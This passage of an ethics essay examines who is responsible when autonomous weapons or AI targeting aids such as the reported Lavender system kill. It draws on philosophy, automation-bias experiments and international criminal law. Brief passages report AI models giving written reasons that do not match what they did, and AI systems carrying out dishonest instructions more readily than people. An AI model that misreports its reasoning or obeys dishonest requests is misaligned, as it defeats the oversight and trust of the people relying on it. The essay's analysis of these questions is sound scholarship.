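This seems to be the most that an agreement can achieve, and it is worth having. In another paper, *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap. If he is right, the widow may find it harder to stop each responsible person from referring her to the next than to find someone who owes her an answer. But Sparrow's complaint still stands, since none of them can say why anyone thought this man should die.

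### What Brody thinks is lost

Brody could accept everything Kiener says, since he thinks people can settle liability by convention. But he thinks no agreement can replace moral accounting. His nine values have no fixed order, so reasonable people may judge an attack differently. Others can therefore ask whoever decides on it to defend her judgement beforehand, when they can still change her mind, and again afterwards, when everyone knows what happened. She can then apply what she learned to the next decision, as Yaalon did in 2003, when the deaths at Salah Shehada's house weighed on him.

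A machine could do something similar at each stage. It could estimate the harm in advance and record what it did, and engineers could retrain it if it made a mistake. After retraining, the colonel's drone might never confuse a tripod with a rocket launcher again. But perhaps nobody in the army would have asked whether the drone should have been hunting for men with tubes on their shoulders in a town where people were at work. Brody calls autonomous weapons amoral rather than immoral. He fears that people who let machines decide will stop using the knowledge of good and evil that Genesis 3:22 attributes to human beings.

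In Sapir, Brody tests this argument on self-driving cars. Critics complain that an algorithm in a car may decide who lives and who dies in an accident. This does not trouble Brody, because a human driver with half a second to react swerves or brakes by reflex, without deliberating. The car's designers have time to think about what it should do, so using the car might increase the moral deliberation that goes into accidents. But leaders can deliberate about whether to bomb a crowded building, and a machine that made the decision would replace their deliberation.

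The contrast is convincing, but it is between hurried and unhurried decisions rather than between cars and weapons. Soldiers at a checkpoint may have three seconds to decide whether the car speeding towards them contains a bomb or a frightened family. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have little more time. If a designer's forethought is better than a driver's reflex, it could also be better than a soldier's reflex. Brody's reasoning therefore gives him no objection to autonomous weapons where nobody would have time to deliberate. He may not mind, since the mistake he warns against is their "broad utilization".

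But armies can create the time pressure themselves. Filler reports that competition with China has led American planners to see speed as necessary for survival and hesitation as a danger. If both sides buy machines to act faster than people can think, more and more attacks will leave no time to deliberate. Time pressure that armies created themselves would be a poor reason to conclude that nothing is lost when the machines decide.

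### Acting for the right reasons

Other writers locate the loss in the moment of killing instead. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, think philosophers' arguments against autonomous weapons have often been weak, but that the widespread aversion to these weapons is justified. The second of their two objections is that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. To support it, they describe a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When his country goes to war against that group for a just cause, he enlists, follows every rule and kills only people he is permitted to kill. Most of us would still be uneasy about sending him. Purves and colleagues conclude that a person's reasons for killing matter even when the killing itself is permissible.

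This is a different concern from Brody's. A soldier might shoot for the right reasons and be unable to put them into words, while a minister might give parliament an excellent justification that had nothing to do with why he ordered the strike. Brody can also answer an objection that causes trouble for Purves and colleagues. The racist soldier is disturbing because he has bad reasons, but a drone without a mind, like a rifle, has no reasons at all. If the drone is a tool, the relevant reasons are those of the person who sent it, and they may be good. Brody can accept this and still ask whether that person ever considered the particular attack.

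The Catholic Church draws a distinction closer to Brody's. In August 2024 the Holy See told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that machines only make technical choices, and it quoted Pope Francis as saying that human beings also decide. Word on Fire's *No Machine Should Choose* (2024) explains that choosing means selecting among options by criteria someone set in advance, while deciding means reflecting on the consequences and on what one owes to the people affected. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who delivered the Holy See's statement, added that no set of algorithms, however complex, could replicate the human ability to decide (Vatican News, 2024).

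That last claim is stronger than the argument needs. The argument requires only that the machines armies can buy do not decide in this sense. Still, the distinction between choosing and deciding shows that putting a human in charge does not guarantee that anyone decides. An officer who works through a checklist and approves whatever passes has made a choice, but has hardly decided anything. Filler worries that commanders will use software as a "moral car wash", so that they see each killing as something a procedure authorised rather than something they did.

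### Do people know why they acted?

Brody compares the machine with a person who knows her own reasons, but psychologists have found that people often don't know theirs. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) asked people to fill in a paper survey of their moral opinions, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements. When the researchers asked them to explain their answers, 69 per cent missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

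An officer who explains a strike a week later may be doing the same thing. She may sincerely say that she weighed the danger to the neighbours when in fact she was tired and trusted her deputy. If so, many of the moral reasons people give after acting are invented. But the people in the experiment were filling in a form for strangers, with nothing at stake, and presumably cared less about their answers than an officer does about a bombing. Reasons given beforehand are also harder to invent, because colleagues hear them before anyone knows how the attack turned out. Even an invented reason has some use, because if the officer says publicly that she would never bomb a house with children next door, people can hold her to it next time.

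Machine decisions might be easier to examine than human ones. Filler observes that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, while a machine can record what information it had and which options it rejected. He distinguishes *traceability*, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from *accountability*, which requires a person who must answer for the result. A good record makes it easier to hold a commander to account, but she must still answer for the result.

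That is true but incomplete, and the written reasons that today's AI models produce may not match what the models actually did. A log of sensor readings is more dependable. It could show that the drone calculated a 91 per cent chance that the surveyor was a fighter, and that the threshold for firing was 90. The widow's lawyer could then ask who chose 90 and why. If an officer picked that number after arguing about how many innocent people it was acceptable to kill by mistake, there is a moral account to give. If an engineer left it at the default setting, there is no such account, even though the record is complete.

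### Would it matter if the machine were better?

In his 2018 column *And you shall be like God, knowing good and evil*, the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham argues that fear of autonomous weapons is mostly a phobia. He also starts from cars. People worry about which values a self-driving car will have, but nobody examines human drivers' values before licensing them. He would let regulators approve several sets of values and passengers choose among them, and he expects that fewer people would die.

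Abraham thinks the same reasoning applies in war. He points out that soldiers or ordinary weapons also malfunction, misidentify civilians and kill from a distance, which are the objections people raise against machines. He doubts that a principle about human discretion could justify giving up a machine that was more careful than a person. He thinks the machine's designers and the people who sent it would be responsible for what it did. Even if there were nobody to put on trial, he thinks that might be acceptable if the machine saved lives.

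Abraham is right that people often demand more of machines than of each other. He is less convincing when he writes that autonomous weapons operate precisely and do not need supervision by fallible humans. He gives no evidence for this, and evidence would be hard to get. Yearly counts of road deaths let us compare drivers with software, but armies seldom publish how many people they kill by mistake, and they may never find out that the man with the tube was a surveyor.

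Brody's argument does not cover the case in which the evidence is good, because he asks us to imagine machines whose results are as reasonable as those of human beings, not better. He also holds that no value always comes first, so he cannot consistently say that moral accounting always outweighs saving lives. By his own method, a leader would have to weigh the two. *Autonomous Weapons Systems for Policing* (2025), a paper on Jewish ethics, shows how someone might do so and reach the opposite conclusion. It accepts that letting a machine kill people violates their dignity, but argues from Jewish legal sources that preserving life and social harmony takes precedence, so an army or police force need not hold back because of the indignity.

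Brody could reply that moral accounting also saves lives, since leaders who have to justify their attacks may launch fewer of them. That is a plausible prediction about how armies behave, but it could be false. If it were false, and the machines killed far fewer people who should have lived, Brody's argument would not be enough to forbid them.

### Deliberating before the launch

Armies can perhaps use careful machines and still hold people morally responsible, because people can deliberate before they launch the weapon. Filler argues that commanders exercise control when they set a system's limits and authorise its use, even if nobody can intervene later. In his view, a commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable has not earned the right to kill with it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) takes a similar view,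 concluding that there are "no killer robots, just us".

A proposal by Abraham's son tests this idea, because it would leave the machine almost nothing to work out. A website would always list five houses in the Gaza Strip, warning their residents to leave. Whenever someone in Gaza fired a rocket at Israel, bombs would automatically destroy those houses. The supposed advantage was that the person who fired the rocket would be the one destroying them. The game theorist Robert Aumann was working on a similar system and wanted it to run without human control so that critics could not call Israelis murderers. Abraham likes his son's plan but rejects the idea that automating it removes responsibility. He does not see what difference it makes whether someone pulls a trigger or builds a system that pulls it.

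He is surely right about that. The people who built the system would have chosen the houses and the conditions for destroying them, so they would be as responsible as any bomber crew. They could also give their reasons in advance, though those reasons would be bad if Ezekiel was right, because families would lose their homes for what somebody else did. But the builders could not reconsider, and the system would not detect that a rocket had gone off by accident, or that a grandmother had gone back inside for her medicine.

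So deliberation before the launch is enough to make people responsible, but whether it gives Brody what he wants depends on how much can change afterwards. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for a week can decide in advance that it should not fire when more than two civilians are nearby. But he cannot foresee that the two civilians will be hostages, or that a ceasefire will be hours away when the drone finds its target. Brody's values conflict over facts like these, and nobody will have weighed them when the drone fires.

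Moral accounting after an attack has practical limits too. If a drone carries out forty attacks in a night, an officer who spends fifteen minutes reviewing each one will need ten hours, and by then the next night's attacks will be about to start. An army that took this accounting seriously would have to limit its attacks to the number its officers could review, and would lose much of the speed it bought the machines for.

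### What it costs to bear the weight

Deliberating about killing can also harm the people who do it. Psychologists use *moral injury* to mean the lasting distress of someone who has done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Shira Maguen and colleagues (2010) studied 2,797 American soldiers returning from Iraq, 40 per cent of whom said they had killed someone or been responsible for a killing. Those who had killed reported more post-traumatic stress symptoms, alcohol abuse, anger and relationship problems, even after the researchers accounted for how much combat the soldiers had seen.

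In a later study of Vietnam veterans (2012), Maguen and colleagues found that those with more experience of killing had about twice the odds of having had suicidal thoughts, after adjusting for combat exposure, post-traumatic stress and depression. The estimate was imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval about 1.1 to 3.7). Neither study can show that killing caused the problems, and neither separates the effect of feeling responsible from the effect of watching someone die.

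Using machines might not spare soldiers as much as these figures suggest. When Blair Wisco and colleagues (2017) surveyed 564 American combat veterans, about 11 per cent were troubled by having violated their own morals, but about 25 per cent were troubled by what they had seen others do. Someone who watches on a screen as a drone kills a surveyor, unable to stop it, could still be in the second group. Similarly, Filler points out that the crews of remotely piloted drones may watch the people they kill for a long time and see the results in detail.

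Filler does not think armies should try to eliminate this suffering altogether. He regards moral injury partly as a signal that violence is still a grave matter, and believes that the burden of killing has historically restrained soldiers. He gives no figures for this restraint, and his view would be hard to defend to a veteran who has nightmares and cannot hold down a job. Moral injury is also an unreliable signal, because a conscientious medic may blame herself for a death she could not have prevented while a man who shot prisoners feels no guilt.

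The philosopher John Danaher argues that relief from such burdens can be a benefit. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers choices in which every option leaves some serious moral claim unmet. People can pretend there is an easy answer, hand the choice to someone else, or take responsibility and live with the result. Handing the choice to another person just gives that person the burden, but a machine would not suffer from it, so Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He does not claim that we always should, or that taking responsibility has no value.

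His argument has some force for soldiers. A nineteen-year-old gunner did not choose the war or the target, and if using a machine spares him the horror of firing at a car with a family in it, it is not obvious that anyone has lost by it. The argument is much weaker for the general who decides to use the machine. She can feel relieved of the choice only if she stops thinking of the deaths as the result of her decision, which they would still be. The relief also does nothing for the people in the car, and if they die, their relatives will want someone to have found the decision difficult.

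An army could try to spare the gunner and still ensure someone faces the choice by letting the machine find the targets and having an officer approve each one. But the officer might not really be deciding.

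## What happens to responsibility when a person approves a machine's target?

Whether the person who approves a machine's target is responsible for the killing depends on what they knew, what they could find out in the time they had, and whether they could have refused. An army that uses a decision-support system can say, perhaps truthfully, that a human being approved every attack, but this shows little because people can approve an attack without giving it any thought.

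### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, into an Israeli military system called Lavender. Six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told him that Lavender scored people there on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it marked as many as 37,000 as suspects.

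The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time, and then let staff treat its list almost as an order. One of them said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human". Staff mainly checked that the target was a man, since the militants were men and a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check could not catch the other mistakes the officers described, such as marking a civil defence worker whose phone use resembled a militant's, or a man who shared a militant's name.

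The army denied much of this and said it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence rather than a list of people to attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Both sides agree that the system exists and that analysts consult it. The 20 seconds, the 37,000 names and the 10 per cent error rate are allegations by anonymous officers. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the army was mostly describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. A rule that analysts must examine each target does not set a minimum time for doing so.

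If the officers' figures are right, one person could check all 37,000 names, at 20 seconds each, in about 206 hours, or a little over five working weeks. About 3,700 of the names would be wrong, though this is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The officers also alleged that the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with a single junior militant. If that is true, people chose that number, and no error by Lavender could excuse them.

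Established news outlets have also reported AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war. Evidence that an army used such software is not evidence that its officers stopped checking what it proposed. A mistaken strike does not show that software was at fault, either. The planners who bombed Salah Shehada's house in 2002 overlooked the neighbours without using artificial intelligence.

### Random advice about whom to kill

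In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson warns that decision-support systems may undermine people's moral agency, partly through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. One way to measure this tendency is to see how often people follow a machine whose advice is worthless.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online each decided whether a simulated drone should fire on twelve destinations. At each destination, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, with a tick over places that held enemies and a tilde over places that held civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave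 its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers had first shown them pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike does.

The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It could not process the photographs at all, and it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 66.7 per cent online. In the laboratory, their accuracy in identifying targets fell from an initial 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

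The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Online, people changed their minds about the target in 67.9 per cent of cases when a humanoid robot disagreed and in 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. A list of names on a screen might well have a similar influence.

It would be unfair to conclude that the participants were foolish. Suppose an officer identifies targets correctly 72 per cent of the time, her software does so 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the officer is

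(0.72 × 0.20) ÷ (0.72 × 0.20 + 0.28 × 0.80) = 0.144 ÷ 0.368 ≈ 39 per cent.

She should therefore change her answer. If the software is only guessing, her chance of being right stays at 72 per cent, so she should ignore it. The online participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale), and it made sense to defer if they believed that. Their mistake was to believe it without evidence, since nobody told them whether the robot had been right.

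An officer who has good evidence that her software is reliable is in a better position, but it is then less clear what her review adds. If the software is right 90 per cent of the time and she has no information beyond what it used, overruling it on a hunch will usually make the decision worse. She improves the decision only if she has information the software lacks, such as that the man on the list works for the civil defence, and twenty seconds is not long enough to find that out.

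Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's advice, or showing the advice only if they ask for it. Their results suggest that the deliberation would have to be fairly demanding, because participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still gave it up. But participants were less likely to abandon an answer if they had been confident in it or had first identified the people on the ground as civilians.

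Holbrook and colleagues did not choose participants for military experience, and they acknowledge that the task does not resemble how armies find targets. They also included no human adviser for comparison, so the participants may simply have been deferring to a second opinion.

### Robot advisers and human advisers

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared robot and human assistants. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked through command exercises, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. They then faced an imaginary war with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill about six million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, which would kill about four million.

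After the cadets chose, the assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human one. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answer.

Some participants might have changed their minds anyway, since Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered three times without advice. But the robot was about as influential as the human. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff likewise found that moral advice from AI and from people had comparable effects across nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. The two studies disagree about which advice works. In Wolff's study, advice to follow a moral rule swayed people, but advice to save the greater number hardly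 did.

People may not trust machines more than they trust each other, but responsibility for bad advice works differently when it comes from a machine. If an officer's deputy recommends a strike on the wrong house, he has to answer for the recommendation, and knowing this gives him a reason to be careful. Software that recommends the same strike may sway the officer just as much, but nobody in the room has to answer for its advice.

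### Does the sense of agency pass to the person in command?

An officer who defers to a machine may also feel that the killing is less her own doing. Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action and its effects the *sense of agency*. They often measure it indirectly, because people tend to describe themselves as they think they should be. When people press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they usually judge the delay to be shorter if they pressed voluntarily than if something made their finger move. Researchers therefore take a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

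Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, used this method to find out what happens when one person obeys another. They tested women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent had two keys, one of which gave the victim a painful electric shock. In one condition the agent chose freely and earned five cents for each shock. In the other the commander told her which key to press, and both earned the money.

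The sense of agency that agents lost under orders did not pass to the commanders. In the 35 women whose results the researchers analysed, agents judged the delay at 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed. Commanders judged it at 475 milliseconds when they only watched and 477 when they gave the orders. By this measure, commanders felt no more agency when they ordered a shock than when they watched someone else decide to give one.

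When the researchers asked the women directly how responsible they had felt, the answers differed from the time estimates. On average the women put their responsibility at 89 per cent as free agents, 41 per cent as agents under orders and 81.5 per cent as commanders. Caspar and colleagues suspect that the commanders were reporting what they knew they ought to feel. But the commanders may have been right about their responsibility, while the time estimates reflected something more basic, such as whether they had moved a finger. The ratings for a commander and an obedient agent add up to more than 100 per cent, so the women did not treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be shared out.

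In a second experiment, with 31 women, the commander gave her orders by pressing a key herself. Commanders still showed no stronger sense of agency when the agent had to obey than when she was free to disobey. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the delay the commanders judged now included the time the agent took to respond, which made it longer and more variable.

The experiments also do not show that giving orders makes people crueller. Participants chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents in the first experiment (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60), but fewer in the second (31.3 against 36.3). Caspar and colleagues tentatively suggest that this changed because the victim in the second experiment could not tell whether the agent or the commander had decided on a shock, so an agent could hide behind the commander. If they are right, whether other people can find out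 who decided on an attack may matter more than who feels like its author.

Soldiers may differ from civilians in this respect. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on cadets, privates and civilian students. Civilians and senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders. Junior cadets and privates showed little or no difference, and junior cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians even when they chose freely. The study compared different people rather than following the same people over time, so it could not establish that officer training was the cause. However, junior cadets who later left the army had a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the army were just keeping the people who felt most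 in control.

None of these experiments involved artificial intelligence, and an officer who approves a machine's target is not quite like either the commanders or the agents who obeyed. The commanders chose without acting, while she acts on a choice the machine has largely made. She is more like the agents, except that a recommendation is not an order and no superior tells her which key to press.

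### Cadets with an aggressive or a cautious AI

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment closer to her situation, by a group at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Cadets played drone operators viewing a grid of 2,500 cells. A hundred grey cells each stood for ten allies, and on about two thirds of the trials a white cell marked an enemy. If the cadet did not attack, the enemy would kill five allies. Attacking would kill the enemy, but might also kill any allies within a few cells.

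The group's later study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), had cadets make similar decisions with no AI, with an AI that leaned towards attacking, and with one that leaned towards restraint. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials. They also said they felt less responsible with either AI than with none, so the effect doesn't seem to have depended on what the AI advised.

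Judging by their time estimates, an indirect measure, however, the cadets had a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult trials than in the easy ones. A difficult choice can apparently feel more like one's own even when a machine is helping to make it. The clear reduction was in how responsible the cadets said they were, so it would be a mistake to say simply that AI reduces the sense of agency.

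### Cheating through a machine

People who feel less responsible may also behave worse. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are less honest when they delegate a task to a machine. In their main task, participants watched rolls of a die and reported the numbers, earning more for higher ones. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, some by setting a dial anywhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. Only 12 to 16 per cent of those who used the dial were honest.

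*AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises a project of 13 experiments with over 8,000 participants. Participants who used a dial could profit from a lie without telling one or asking for one. AI systems also carried out dishonest instructions more often than human assistants did, and their built-in safeguards were inadequate. Many participants said afterwards that they would rather do such tasks themselves in future.

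People sometimes seem to look for this kind of cover. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants who involved an AI in deciding how much money to give another person gave significantly less. Those who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve the AI, presumably because being openly selfish would have bothered them more.

An army's software can have something like the dial in the dice experiment, though many people who would cheat a researcher out of a few coins would never risk a stranger's life. One of Yuval Abraham's sources said that superiors kept demanding more targets. An officer can meet such a demand by lowering the score at which the system marks someone as a militant. He never has to say that he wants to bomb people who are probably civilians, though a low enough threshold will have that result.

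In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Köbis first names the user as responsible when a machine behaves unethically, especially a user who knowingly or subtly encourages it. He also says that interfaces should make it harder to hide behind the machine. This seems right about the officer and the threshold, because the officer knows what he is asking for, even if being vague may make him feel better.

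### Whom do other people blame?

Other people's reactions matter too, because an officer's responsibility depends partly on what others can fairly demand of her. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that people could want punishment that nobody deserves. When someone causes harm, people want somebody to blame and punish, and they will still want this if a machine causes the harm and no human is at fault. Danaher called this mismatch a *retribution gap*. He worried that people would punish scapegoats, or lose faith in the law when no one was punished.

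Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's bombing case. A general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human in half the stories and an autonomous system called EMEX2 in the other half. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how wrong the bombing was and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

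Respondents thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether a robot or a human pilot carried it out. They held the robot less responsible than the pilot, but its average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. Sparrow had expected people to balk at the idea of a morally responsible machine, but these respondents mostly did not.

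In all three countries, people held the general more responsible for sending the machine, EMEX2, than for sending the human pilot. The difference was moderate, between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations. (The paper later describes people as partly excusing him when he used a machine, which contradicts these results.) Even so, they held him less responsible than a human pilot who had dropped the bomb himself.

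The average rating for pilot and general together was about the same in both versions. When the pilot was a robot, the pilot's rating fell and the general's rose by roughly as much, as if people had a fixed amount of responsibility to assign and were looking for someone to assign it to. That fits Danaher's prediction fairly well. But Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, not punishment, so they did not show that anyone wanted the general to suffer. Some participants may just have thought, as many philosophers do, that a general who sends an unpredictable weapon is more responsible for what happens.

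The story also has no person who approves EMEX2's choice of target. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* describes a closer case, though from law rather than war. In that study, 300 people judged a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. They held the human less responsible as the AI's part grew, with ratings falling from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 out of 7, while the AI's rating rose from 1.99 to 4.76.

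The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish fears that institutions will blame human operators for accidents they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone* (Elish 2019), the operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had switched itself off. The crew had to fly by hand in confusing conditions, and years of automated flying had prepared them badly for this. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors.

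A later accident shows why such cases are hard to judge. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Police said the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk and that the company did too little to check that its drivers stayed alert. Vasquez was at fault, but her job was to watch a machine for hours in case it made a mistake, which almost anyone would do badly, and Uber had reason to know that.

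An officer who approves a long list of targets would be easy to blame in the same way, because her name is on the approval and it is simpler to court-martial a lieutenant than to investigate a contractor or a general's policy. If the army can foresee from experiments like Holbrook's that people in her position will defer to the machine, it cannot treat her signature as a safeguard and then claim that it didn't expect her to defer.

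### When does approval make a person responsible?

An officer's sense of responsibility may not match her actual responsibility. The cadets who said they felt less responsible with an AI may have been excusing themselves, or they may have noticed correctly that they had less control. We can't learn which from experiments of this kind, because the answer depends on what responsibility requires. Also, no one in these studies killed a real person or expected to.

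*Meaningful human control* means that a person's involvement in an attack is informed and free enough for that person to be responsible for it. Diplomats use the phrase, but mostly without saying what makes control meaningful. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out what it requires in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They start from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action if it comes from their own way of making decisions and that way responds to reasons. A person who would have stopped on seeing a good reason to stop has this kind of control, but someone acting under a compulsion may not.

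Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to a whole system of people and machines, which must meet two conditions:

- *Tracking.* The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. If the presence of a child is a reason not to attack, then the system must be less likely to attack when a child is there.
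- *Tracing.* It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

A system can fail both conditions even when a person approves every attack, and it could in principle meet both without anyone approving each one. This is an advantage of the theory, because it explains what is wrong with a 20-second check without implying that human approval is worthless.

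An army could also test whether its officers' approval tracks the facts. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are mistakes. If the officers reject 80 of the mistakes and few of the other targets, their approval tracks the facts. If they reject only five of the mistakes, or reject 80 targets at random, it does not, however seriously they take the work. Airports test luggage screeners by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. An army could likewise add targets it knows to be wrong to the list, make sure that nobody can act on them, and count how many its officers reject. An army that has never done this does not know whether its officers' approval makes any difference.

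To see what tracing adds, suppose the colonel's drone had sent its pictures of the surveyor to a lieutenant and waited for her approval. She has 20 seconds to decide and 30 more pictures in the queue. Nobody has told her that the drone misclassifies tripods as rocket launchers. She sees a man with a tube on his shoulder and a 91 per cent confidence score, and approves. She helped kill him, and she can be asked why she agreed to work this way. But she did not know enough about the drone, or have enough time to look, to be fully responsible for taking him for a fighter. The colonel bears far more responsibility, because he had read the report about tripods and did not pass it on.

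Now suppose she has read the report, can order the drone to circle again, and has turned down several targets that week without getting into trouble. If she approves the attack, she is responsible for it. She may not be to blame, because the man may have looked like a fighter from every angle, but she can tell his widow what she saw and why she thought it was enough. The colonel is still responsible for sending the drone.

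The approving officer's freedom to refuse matters as much as her knowledge. She will learn to approve targets if she has to explain every rejection but no approvals, or if her superiors count how many targets she clears in a shift. The people who set those rules are responsible for the predictable effects on her decisions, just as the officer who lowers the threshold is responsible for the extra names on the list.

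Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions do not guarantee that an attack is justified, or that anyone can explain why a particular person died. A system that perfectly tracked its commanders' intentions would carry out a cruel policy if they had one. If Israeli commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, better control over the software would not have saved those civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that such commanders are ignoring relevant moral reasons, but then the conditions would require good judgement as well as control. Sparrow thinks an army owes the enemy's relatives an explanation for a death, but tracing may lead to a general who never heard of the surveyor. The widow might get an answer only if someone like the second lieutenant had really looked at the picture.

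If the officers who spoke to Yuval Abraham were telling the truth, it is easy to find people responsible for the mistaken killings. Somebody knew from the sample that about one name in ten was wrong and decided that analysts need not look for the mistakes. Somebody else may have decided how many names to demand each day. The people who made these decisions had time to think and knew roughly what would follow. The analyst who had 20 seconds to approve a name shares the responsibility to the extent that he knew the error rate and could have refused to go on. By his own account, he knew that his approval was only a rubber stamp.

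## Whom does the law hold responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully?

In 2025 the international lawyer Marta Bo noted in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that no court had yet tried anyone for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. We therefore have to use rules that states wrote with human soldiers in mind to predict what a court would do. The colonel's drone is a reasonable test case. The colonel sent it over an enemy town after reading a report that it mistook tripods for rocket launchers, and three hours later it killed a surveyor without anyone approving the attack.

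The attack was very probably unlawful. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The colonel could have made the drone send back a picture before firing, or kept it away from streets where people were working, and he did neither. But only serious violations of the laws of war are war crimes, so the surveyor's widow might be able to show that the army broke the law but not that anyone in it committed a crime.

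### The colonel on trial

The Rome Statute is the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. One death would probably not reach that court, which takes only grave cases, and the United States, Russia and Israel have not joined it. But many countries have copied the statute's definitions into their own law. Under Article 8, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. A prosecutor would have to prove roughly four things:

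1. The surveyor was a civilian and was not taking part in the fighting.
2. The colonel directed an attack against him.
3. The colonel took part in the crime in one of the ways that Article 25 lists.
4. He acted with the intent and knowledge that Article 30 requires.

The surveyor was clearly a civilian, but it is less clear whether the colonel attacked him. According to Bo, the lawyer Paola Gaeta is uncertain whether an attack caused by an AI system's failure counts as the user's act. That doubt seems excessive here, since the colonel sent an armed machine to kill people who fitted a description. But he directed his attack against men with rocket launchers, and the drone misidentified the surveyor as one of them.

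Article 25 covers people who commit a crime alone, with others or through another person, and people who order it, encourage it or help with it. Most of these provisions assume that a second human being is involved. The colonel cannot commit a crime "through another person" if his drone is not a person, but he can commit it alone, just as a man who shoots his neighbour with a rifle commits the murder himself. If the colonel had deliberately sent the drone to kill civilians, the prosecutor would have no difficulty applying Article 25.

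The drone's engineers would be harder to convict. Someone who helps with a crime is guilty under Article 25 only if he acted for the purpose of making it easier, and an engineer who underestimated the problem with tripods had no such purpose. The company that built the drone could not be a defendant, because the court tries only human beings.

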